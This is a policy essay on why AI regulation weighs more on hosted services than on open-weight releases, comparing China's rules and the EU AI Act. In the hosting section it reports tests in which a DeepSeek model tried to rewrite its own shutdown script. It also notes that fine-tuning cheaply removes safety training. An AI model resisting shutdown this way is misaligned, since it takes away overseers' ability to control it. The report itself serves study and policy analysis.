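# Why AI rules often bind hosted services more tightly than open-weight releases

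## Hosted models, open weights and the conflict between two principles

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models offer them to the public in two main ways. In a hosted service, the model runs on its provider's or a licensee's computers, and people reach it through an app, a website or an interface for other software. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model itself as a file that anyone can download, run and modify. Governments have started to write rules for both, but many of those rules appear to fall mainly on hosted services, because a service has a known operator whom an authority can register, inspect and fine. Once a file is public, copies of it may have no such operator, and the developer cannot recall them. This creates some tension between regulating what is easiest to regulate and regulating what is hardest to undo. The extent of that tension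 depends on what the developer gives away in each case.

### From an app to a downloadable file

A language model turns a user's request into numbers and puts them through a long series of calculations. Its weights are the numerical parameters in those calculations, which training has adjusted until the output is useful. The weights determine how the model prioritises different parts of its input, and so capture what it has learned (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculations, are enough to run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, second *International AI Safety Report*), but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing.

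People often call such releases "open source", usually inaccurately. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach a licence that forbids certain uses. The licence is weak protection in practice, so control depends more on who holds the weights than on what the licence permits. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms prohibit.

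*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have refined the list. The table follows the version in the *International AI Safety Report* but leaves out models that outsiders cannot use at all.

| Level of access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| App or website | Send requests through the provider's own product | Midjourney v7 |
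| Application programming interface (API) | Send requests to the hosted model from other software | Claude 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model with further training while the provider keeps the weights | GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | Run and modify a copy on one's own or rented computers | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights with code and data | Also examine how the developer built the model | BLOOM |

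The most important boundary here is between hosted fine-tuning and download. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can change its behaviour a good deal, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that fine-tuning can strip safety features from closed models too. But the altered version stays on the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect or delete it. Once a model has been released for download, nobody can do that for all the copies. Hosted access, including fine-tuning, is a form of structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Under structured access, the developer offers capabilities through an interface it controls, so it can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

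However, not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a component from practical access to it, which also requires computing infrastructure and technical skill. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many users reach them through a company's servers.

### The day after release

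Suppose a developer learns from an outside researcher, the day after releasing a model, that the model gives working instructions for attacking hospital computers. The developer's options depend almost entirely on how it released the model.

A host can respond in several ways, from mild to drastic. It can suspend the accounts involved, and the signals it sees can help identify them. According to Stout (2026) in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an API owner can observe account creation, payment signals, proxy use and query patterns long before any regulator can. The host can also add a filter that blocks a class of requests or answers. Such filters can make a large difference without making a model safe. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in tests by the evaluator Concordia AI, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown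 script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters running. Finally, the host can retrain the model and give every user the new version at once.

Finally, it can switch the model off. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time and disabled both models for all customers worldwide. An export order prompted that withdrawal, but a host could use the same power if it discovered a danger after release.

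A publisher of weights can do much less. It can warn the public, remove the file from its own pages, ask distribution platforms (sites such as Hugging Face, where people download weights) to do the same, and issue a corrected version. It cannot make anyone install the correction, and copies already downloaded keep working. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, released with the models in August 2025, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

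In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published a model named WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours. They explained in a post, which Android Authority reproduced, that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Nobody had shown WizardLM 2 to be dangerous, so the episode is not evidence of harm, but it is good evidence that withdrawing a model on the day of its release can come too late to stop copies from spreading.

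A developer can undo a hosted release far more fully than an open-weight one, but the difference is one of degree. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model file from the main platforms puts a significant barrier before casual malicious users, though not before motivated ones. A host, meanwhile, cannot undo everything. A rival may already have copied some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Closing those accounts does not remove the answers already collected. Thieves might also take a closed model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

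An open-weight model that another company serves falls in between. According to its help pages, OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss through its own API; users run the models on their own machines, on rented cloud computers or through services such as Hugging Face's. Each company that serves the model is a host to its own customers and can suspend them, filter their requests or stop offering the model. It has no control over a competitor's customers or a copy on a private server, and OpenAI cannot order any of these hosts to act. Control is therefore split among several companies, and a customer shut out by one can go to another.

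### Two principles that can point in opposite directions

People have drawn two different lessons from these facts. The first is that the harder a release is to reverse, the more evidence about the model's dangers the developer should need beforehand. One reason is that a developer that underestimates a danger can fix or withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights it has published. The other is that the two kinds of release need different tests. Tests of a hosted service can include its filters, but published weights come without them, and users may remove the safeguards built in by training. Bengio and colleagues accordingly hold that developers of open-weight models should carry out the usual assessments for closed models and additional testing. Özcan and colleagues would let developers open advanced models only on credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks.

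Some developers have acted on the principle. OpenAI postponed its open-weight release in July 2025 to run more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, as saying "This one can't be deprecated" (retired).

DeepSeek went further in a risk policy of December 3, 2026. It offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, and under the policy each channel needs its own approval. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, gives the details. DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the guardrails of its service, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then compares the candidate with existing models:

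- A model weaker than the best open-weight model already available can go out in both forms after ordinary evaluation.
- A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the leading models overall, needs a further analysis against fixed "red lines" before any decision on release.
- For a model that reaches the level of the leading models, DeepSeek rules out publishing the weights unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which the company records internally.

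Comparing a release with existing models gives a rough estimate of marginal risk, the danger that the release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. All this is still a company's promise to judge itself. On December 4, Guancha (观察者网) noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and it worked from copies that users had saved.

The second principle is that lawmakers should place duties on parties that they can identify and that control the relevant conduct. Stout argues for this under the heading "Police the API, Not the Model". He argues that the firms that provide access may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost, while restrictions on freely copied files would burden research and defensive uses and do little to hinder a determined adversary. The principle has considerable merit, because an order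 to monitor users is useless if the person who receives it cannot see any users. But it can lead lawmakers to place duties on whichever parties they can regulate, whether or not those parties pose the greatest risk.

An invented case shows how the two principles can conflict. A company called Larkfield has trained a model, and its testers disagree about whether it would help an untrained person attack a city's water pumps. The law in Larkfield's country requires anyone who operates a public AI service to register, test the model, screen requests and report serious misuse within three days. Larkfield first plans a subscription service, which would have to meet all these requirements. If the more worried testers proved right, the company could block questions about pumps the same afternoon. Larkfield then decides to upload the weights instead. Because it operates no service, none of the requirements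 apply, and if the worried testers are right, nobody can correct the mistake. The first principle called for more evidence before the upload than before the subscription service, but the law follows the second principle and required evidence only for the service.

Lawmakers could satisfy both principles by requiring a test before any upload, because Larkfield is identifiable on the day it uploads the file and controls the conduct that matters at that moment. They could not carry over the duties to screen requests and report misuse, since Larkfield no longer sees the requests after the upload. Better drafting can therefore remove only part of the conflict, and the rest comes from the nature of the release. MacCarthy would narrow that remaining part too. He wants the same risk reduction from developers whether or not they publish the weights, and he observes that the law can still reach distribution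 platforms and cloud companies after the developer has lost control.

### Three questions to put to any rule

It is often hard to tell from a rule's stated purpose whether it favours open releases, so it helps to check whom the rule applies to. A rule for developers would cover Larkfield under both of its plans, a rule for service operators would cover it under only one, and a rule for distribution platforms would cover a company that Larkfield may never have dealt with. Copies that someone other than the developer has modified, and perhaps republished, make the matter harder. As Bengio and colleagues remark, it is unclear who should be responsible for them.

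Whether a duty applies also depends on which act triggers it. A company can train a model above a certain size, offer a service to the public, publish a file or export a product without doing the others. In Larkfield's country, the trigger was operating a service, which was enough to exempt the upload from every obligation.

A developer can test and document a model before release, however it plans to release it. Continuing duties, such as monitoring use, reporting incidents or withdrawing a model, are harder to perform once the weights are public. The publisher can report misuse it hears of and withdraw its own copy, but it cannot monitor or withdraw the copies others hold. Özcan and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users because monitoring open-weight models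 after release is hard.

If nobody can perform a duty for open-weight releases, its effect depends on how authorities enforce it, not on its wording alone. If they ignore it for those releases, the rule binds only hosts, although its wording covers everyone. If they enforce it strictly, no developer can lawfully publish weights, and the rule restricts open releases far more than hosted services.

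For that reason, the claim that AI rules "often" bind hosted services more tightly should be tested against particular laws and decisions. Policymakers have considered both special requirements for open-weight models and exemptions for them from duties such as reporting. Even a case that looks clear may be uncertain. According to MacCarthy, the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. But in October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the government had not published the framework and that it was still unclear which models it covered.

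## China's rules for public AI services and its open-weight releases

China's main regulation on generative AI works much like the rules in Larkfield's imaginary country. It places extensive duties on anyone who offers an AI service to the Chinese public and almost none on a developer who only publishes weights. Chinese companies have published some of the world's most capable open-weight models, with their government's encouragement. In October 2026, however, the commerce ministry proposed export controls that would cover some transfers of the models themselves but not hosted services.

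### What brings a company under the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, and the Measures took effect that August. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio or video, according to the English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The article excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

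The Measures apply to anyone who offers a service to the public, regardless of the model's size or abilities. A company could train a very dangerous model for its own staff without coming under the Measures, though other Chinese laws, such as those on data and cybersecurity, would still apply. Offering the model to the public only through an API is still covered, because Article 22 counts anyone who serves the public through "programmable interfaces and other means" as a provider.

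The government narrowed the rules' scope by adding the exclusion after public comments on an April 2023 draft, according to *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023). The exclusion greatly reduced the compliance burden on developers at the research stage and reassured companies that wanted to use AI tools internally. The draft also required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before opening a service (Library of Congress, 2023), but Article 17 of the final text requires one only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A general chatbot open to everyone is the obvious example, since it could shape opinion or help people organise.

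### One model on two routes

Before opening a chatbot to the public in China, a Chinese developer must carry out a security assessment and file a description of its algorithm with the authorities. The developer is then responsible for the chatbot's output as a producer of online content. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop generating and transmitting that output, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter. If it discovers a user breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter. Inspectors can ask the developer to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. Penalties come mainly from other statutes, but where those set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings and, in serious cases, order the developer to suspend the service.

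The developer must also label the chatbot's output. Article 12 requires labels on content such as images and video, and since September 1, 2025, separate labelling measures have required visible marks on synthetic content and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

If the same developer uploads the weights to a site abroad without opening a chatbot, none of these duties apply on an ordinary reading of Article 2, because a downloadable file is not a service that generates content for the mainland public. Like Larkfield, the developer could not perform most of them after the upload anyway.

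The duties apply again when a Chinese company downloads the weights and builds a product on them, such as a homework app. That company is the provider, although it did not train the model. It can do much of what the Measures require because it has a copy of the weights and can filter or retrain the model. It may struggle to explain the sources of the original training data if the developer withheld them. It must also use a base model from a lawful source.

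| Duty | Chatbot for the Chinese public | Weights uploaded abroad, no Chinese service | Chinese app built on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing, if the service can influence opinion | Developer | Nobody | App company |
| Stopping and correcting illegal output | Developer | Nobody | App company |
| Labelling output | Developer | Nobody | App company |
| Acting on illegal use and reporting it | Developer | Nobody | App company |
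| Lawful training data and base model | Developer | Nobody under the Measures | App company, for its base model and its own training |
| Registering an export of listed technology (since October 2026) | Nobody | Developer | Nobody |

Companies such as DeepSeek don't separate the two routes as cleanly as the table does. When a developer trains one model for both, the effects of the training it does to satisfy the Measures remain in the weights it publishes. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models carry some political discipline in their weights at release. The Measures thus indirectly affect open-weight models, but this effect is fragile because users can try to train that discipline away.

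A company abroad that runs the weights for customers abroad has no obligations under the Measures. If people in mainland China can reach its service and the service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. Chinese regulators can therefore act against a service hosted inside or outside China, but they have no comparable provision for a copy on a private computer.

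### When a platform adapts an open model

Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a case about what an AI platform's operator owes to someone harmed by the platform's output. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, ruled against the operator of an image-generation platform. The platform offered LoRA models, small add-on files that adapt a larger image model to a particular style or character. The plaintiff held exclusive licensing rights to images of Ultraman, a fictional character, and users had generated substantially similar pictures.

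The court held the operator liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement. The operator had not taken adequate steps to prevent the infringement, which breached both the Interim Measures and the earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media). It had a higher duty of care because it served end users directly, had modified an open-source model for specific uses, and profited directly from the images. The court therefore expected it to understand what users were likely to generate in those settings and to take corresponding care.

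Just Security infers that commercial use and modification can turn a neutral supplier of technology into an active contributor to infringement. This reading seems fair and gives businesses that adapt open models a reason to restore safeguards. However, the ruling gives little guidance on the original publisher of a model, who may not serve the end users or earn anything from a particular image. The ruling also concerns copyright, where the injured party can find the infringing images online and sue the platform. If an attacker used a privately modified copy of a model to break into someone's computers, the victim would have no platform to sue.

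### Public information or dangerous capability

The gap between the first two columns may simply reflect what the government was worried about in 2023. If so, the Measures protect the public information environment and were never meant to control what a skilled attacker can do with a model.

Much of the text supports the view that the rules are meant to control influence on the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false. Whether a service must undergo a security assessment depends on its influence over public opinion. No article addresses whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The exclusion of private development also fits this view, because a model that only its engineers can use has no influence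 on the public, however dangerous it may be.

In an official question-and-answer text, reproduced in the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the government cites false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as reasons for the rules. These concerns go beyond political censorship, but they are still mostly problems with services that deal with the public. The main exception in the Measures is the duty to act against users who break the law, which would cover fraud or hacking through a chatbot.

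If public information is the main concern, an open-weight release is also a smaller loophole than it seems. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using downloaded models. Anyone who wants to reach many Chinese citizens has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. The authorities can therefore control how widely a model's output spreads without controlling who has the weights.

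That reasoning does not apply to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A person planning an attack does not need an audience, so they never have to use a regulated platform. The public-information explanation for why the Measures leave out open weights is probably right, but it gives no reason to think the omission is safe.

### Export controls that start from the weights

By summer 2026, Chinese officials were discussing capability more directly. In July, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that they had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carried the report and linked the talks to concern about US models such as Anthropic's Mythos, known for its ability to find software vulnerabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce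 ministry led the meetings, which covered both open and closed models. ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) relayed from Reuters that the limits might apply only to future models, or that the government might never adopt them.

On October 16, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued a milder notice, which contained one binding rule and one proposal. The rule took effect the same day and requires a company to register before it exports any technology on an attached list. Exporting includes selling the rights to a technology, licensing it for use abroad, or the company itself passing into foreign control. The proposal would add the listed technologies, 40 in all and 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The public had until November 15 to comment on it.

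Registration already affects open-weight releases. Within a week, the developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration needed to open-source several recent and forthcoming models and license them overseas (第一财经, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). DeepSeek had cleared the same step, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The speed suggests that the procedure is light. The commerce ministry asks mainly who is exporting the technology, who will receive it and in which country, what it is for and how much it will earn. These questions suit a contract between two companies better than an upload, which anyone in the world may receive. They do not cover safety test results, so registration records a release without requiring evidence that the model is safe.

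The proposed catalogue would go further by restricting exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), an article from the business news outlet Caixin (财新网). In an interview in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The treatment of a restricted model therefore depends on how foreigners access it.

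| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside export control |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside export control |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Export control, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installation on a customer's computers abroad | Export control |
| New open-source release | Export control, with an automatic licence |
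| Model already public | Outside export control |

In one respect, this reverses the Interim Measures. Users of a hosted model receive answers while the weights stay with the provider, so the ministry sees no transfer of technology, but it treats handing over the weights as a transfer. This reasoning is close to that behind the reversibility principle. It also explains the easier treatment of a developer's own cloud, where the spokesperson described the risk as relatively controllable.

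The reason for the proposed export limit does not explain why it treats open releases more leniently. A developer that installs a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers would need to go through export licensing, but a developer that publishes the same model to everyone, including the bank, would receive a licence almost as soon as it applied. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China, which puts it above the proposed limit. K3 would be exempt because Moonshot published its full weights in July, and a successor of the same size would qualify for an automatic licence if Moonshot published that too.

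The spokesperson justified the exception as support for an open-source ecosystem, which is an industrial aim. The exception applies even to some plainly dangerous abilities, such as AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. That technology is on the restricted list, but the automatic licence for open-sourcing AI technologies has no stated exclusion for it. The list of prohibited exports is a firmer barrier. It includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also includes the core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. A company cannot obtain a licence for a prohibited export, so publishing such a model would presumably also be illegal.

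### Tiered review or an undecided balance

Two months before the October notice, Cheung and Wang (2026) argued in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing was converging on a graded system. They rely partly on a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May. At the roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a filing process for basic open-source technology, and export controls with a security assessment for frontier technology. Under Chen's proposal, developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a "negative list" that would bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesize components of chemical or biological weapons. By late July, a commentary account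 run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

Cheung and Wang acknowledge that all this was still under discussion among scholars and in official media. The October proposal gives their reading some support, since it leaves most AI technology unrestricted, restricts some and prohibits a little. But the resemblance is weakest for frontier models. Chen would have made developers undergo a security assessment before opening a frontier model, which is when an evidence requirement would take effect, whereas the proposal offers them an automatic licence.

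Beijing has several reasons to be lenient with open-weight releases. Cheung and Wang point out that China has far less computing power than the United States, and that open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and domestic chipmakers optimise for them. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can also run an open-weight model offline, where no provider can cut them off. An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because the only actor with enough computing power to threaten China's national security is the United States, which already has stronger models. This argument is more convincing for rival states than for criminals, who may need to rent only enough computing power for a single attack.

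Webster is more cautious about where the policy is heading. He notes that Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech called for openness as well as security and "controllability", and he concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. He adds that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights "through legal or other means". A release that no written rule forbids may therefore still depend on official tolerance. Webster infers that officials knew about Kimi K3 and similar models and did not find the risk unacceptable.

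Webster expects Chinese officials to intervene only if a risk they cannot mitigate outweighs the economic and reputational benefits of open releases. A serious cyberattack on Chinese systems could prompt them to act. So could a demonstration that a model helps to create a pathogen, although officials might then require safer training data instead of imposing a ban. They may also believe they have time, because leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the best American ones by the estimate Webster cites, so new dangers should appear in the United States first. That delay helps only if someone notices the danger and Beijing acts before developers release the next model.

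The October rules would make it easier to act in time, because registration gives the ministry advance notice of a release, and the ministry could replace the automatic licence with a real review without building a new system. Broader legislation may follow. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover the development work that Article 2 now excludes. Legislators have not yet adopted a text, so it is unclear whether the standards would bind a company that only publishes weights.

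## What the EU AI Act asks of hosted and downloadable models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers developers who publish weights as well as those who host models. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, which can include uploading its weights. China's Interim Measures apply only when someone offers a service to the public. Larkfield, the imaginary company that considered both a subscription service and an upload, would come under the EU Act either way. The Act exempts some open releases from some of its requirements, but this exemption does not cover the most powerful models.

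### When an upload brings a developer under the Act

The duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is placed on the market when it first becomes available there, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or another route. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's examples include a public repository, and that free releases count as well as paid ones.

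The release must take place in the course of a commercial activity, which is harder to judge for a university than for a company. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. But Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that this exemption covers use within a laboratory or by a research partner, not publication. A research group that uploads a model alongside a conference paper could therefore come under the Act, even if it works outside the EU. Wernick and Meding consider this a flaw because academics lack the time, money and expertise to comply. If their reading is right, research models are also a clear exception to the pattern of lighter rules for open weights, because publishing them ends the exemption.

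As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, lists what every provider of such a model owes unless an exemption applies:

- technical documentation, including test results, which authorities can request;
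- information for companies that build products on the model;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- a public summary of the content used in training.

None of these duties requires seeing how people use the model, so they are no harder for a publisher of weights to meet than for a host.

### What an open licence excuses

Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models from both documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54(6) also exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

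Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). An AI system is a product that combines a model with other components, such as a user interface. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, policing and medical devices.

To earn the exemptions for models, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A licence that bans military uses, as Meta's does, may not qualify. This could affect many releases. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.8% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face had custom licences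 with use restrictions.

To keep the exemption, the developer must also not monetise the model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, lists paid technical support and related services as forms of monetisation. A company that gives away its weights but sells support for them could lose the exemption.

The documentation exemption is based on the view that open release already provides transparency. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* describes models released on these terms as ensuring high levels of transparency and openness. This view is only partly convincing because, although anyone can test published weights, the weights do not reveal what the developer tested or found, and voluntary documentation is uneven. For smaller models, the Act treats open releases more leniently than hosted ones, but only in its requirements for documentation and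 representation.

### The threshold for systemic risk

Both exemptions for models do not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page states the principle that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act's obligations.

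A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but its duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, number of users and access to tools.

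Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, shows roughly where the line falls. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, report that the larger model has 70 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it on 15 trillion tokens (small units of text) and later on about 2 trillion more, which included images and audio. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six:

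6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 operations

This excludes the comparatively small amount of later fine-tuning. Apertus is therefore below the threshold, but a model of the same size trained on about 24 trillion tokens would cross it. The Apertus team published documentation for the model's first version anyway, based on the Act's template, so a public research project can evidently meet that part of the Act's requirements.

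*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places four further duties on the developer of a model above the threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures, and protect the model and the hardware behind it against cyberattacks. The article makes no exception for open-source models.

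### One model released in four ways

Suppose Larkfield is based outside the EU and trains two versions of its model, a small one using 7 × 10^24 operations and a large one using 3 × 10^25. It can host either version and keep the weights private, or publish the weights under a licence that meets the Act's conditions. The table applies if the Commission has not designated the small version as posing systemic risk.

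| Duty | Small, hosted | Small, open | Large, hosted | Large, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | Owed in full | Exempt | Owed in full | Owed in full |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Owed in full | Owed in full | Owed in full | Owed in full |
| Representative in the EU | Owed in full | Exempt | Owed in full | Owed in full |
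| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Not required | Not required | Owed in full | Owed in full |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Not required | Not required | Owed in full | Owed, but mitigation is hard to perform after publication |
| Security of the model | Not required | Not required | Owed in full | Owed, but hard to perform after publication |
| Monitoring | Not required | Not required | Owed in full | Owed, but hard to perform after publication |
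| Serious-incident reporting | Not required | Not required | Owed in full | Owed, but hard to perform after publication |

Publishing the small version saves Larkfield some documentation and the cost of a representative. Publishing the large version exempts it from nothing.

The lower right of the table needs explaining. Larkfield can test the large version before publishing it and can keep testing its own copy afterwards, but any safeguard has to be in the weights before the upload. Security keeps a thief from releasing the model before Larkfield has finished its tests, so it matters only until the upload makes the weights public.

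The duty to monitor follows from Article 55's requirements to assess risks arising from the model's use and to keep track of incidents, though the article does not list monitoring separately. A publisher of open weights does not see users' requests, so it may never learn that its model was used in an attack, particularly if the attacker used a renamed and modified copy.

### What the Code of Practice adds

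The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

Signatories must submit a detailed Model Report when they place a model with systemic risk on the market, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). They must reassess the model if its capabilities change materially, but they decide what counts as material. Kwon and Casper raise this as a problem for models that companies use internally and update continually. Open weights have a different version of the problem. People may find better ways to prompt or fine-tune the unchanged published file, so its practical abilities can grow without any action by the developer.

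For open models, the Code relies mainly on steps taken before release, but some of the monitoring methods it suggests don't require access to users' requests. A developer can, for example, collect feedback or watch software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse. The Code's security commitments for a model end once its weights are available for public download, so developers don't have to protect a file that is already public.

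The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. Signatories have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a publisher that never learns of an incident does not miss a deadline. Hosts and publishers have the same deadlines, but a host is likely to learn of more incidents and so will have more to report.

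### Who answers for a modified copy

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become a provider, but the Commission expects this to happen rarely. Its guidelines apply this status when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. According to Freshfields, if the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. A modifier who exceeds the threshold needs to document only the modification and the new training data.

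Someone who modified a copy of Larkfield's large model would have to use 10^25 operations on the changes to become the provider of the modified copy. Removing the model's safeguards would take far fewer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning can undo safety training at low cost while largely preserving the model's abilities. In one of the cited studies, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened safeguards.

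Modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues describe a study of techniques applied after training, most of which improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning methods typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. If a fivefold gain applied to Larkfield's small version, it would perform on the relevant tasks like a model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. Yet whoever modified it would have used only a small fraction of the compute needed to become a provider. The gains depend on the task, so the small version would not necessarily match a larger model in general. But a model could still gain a dangerous ability after its release without anyone acquiring the duty to evaluate it, unless the Commission designated the model.

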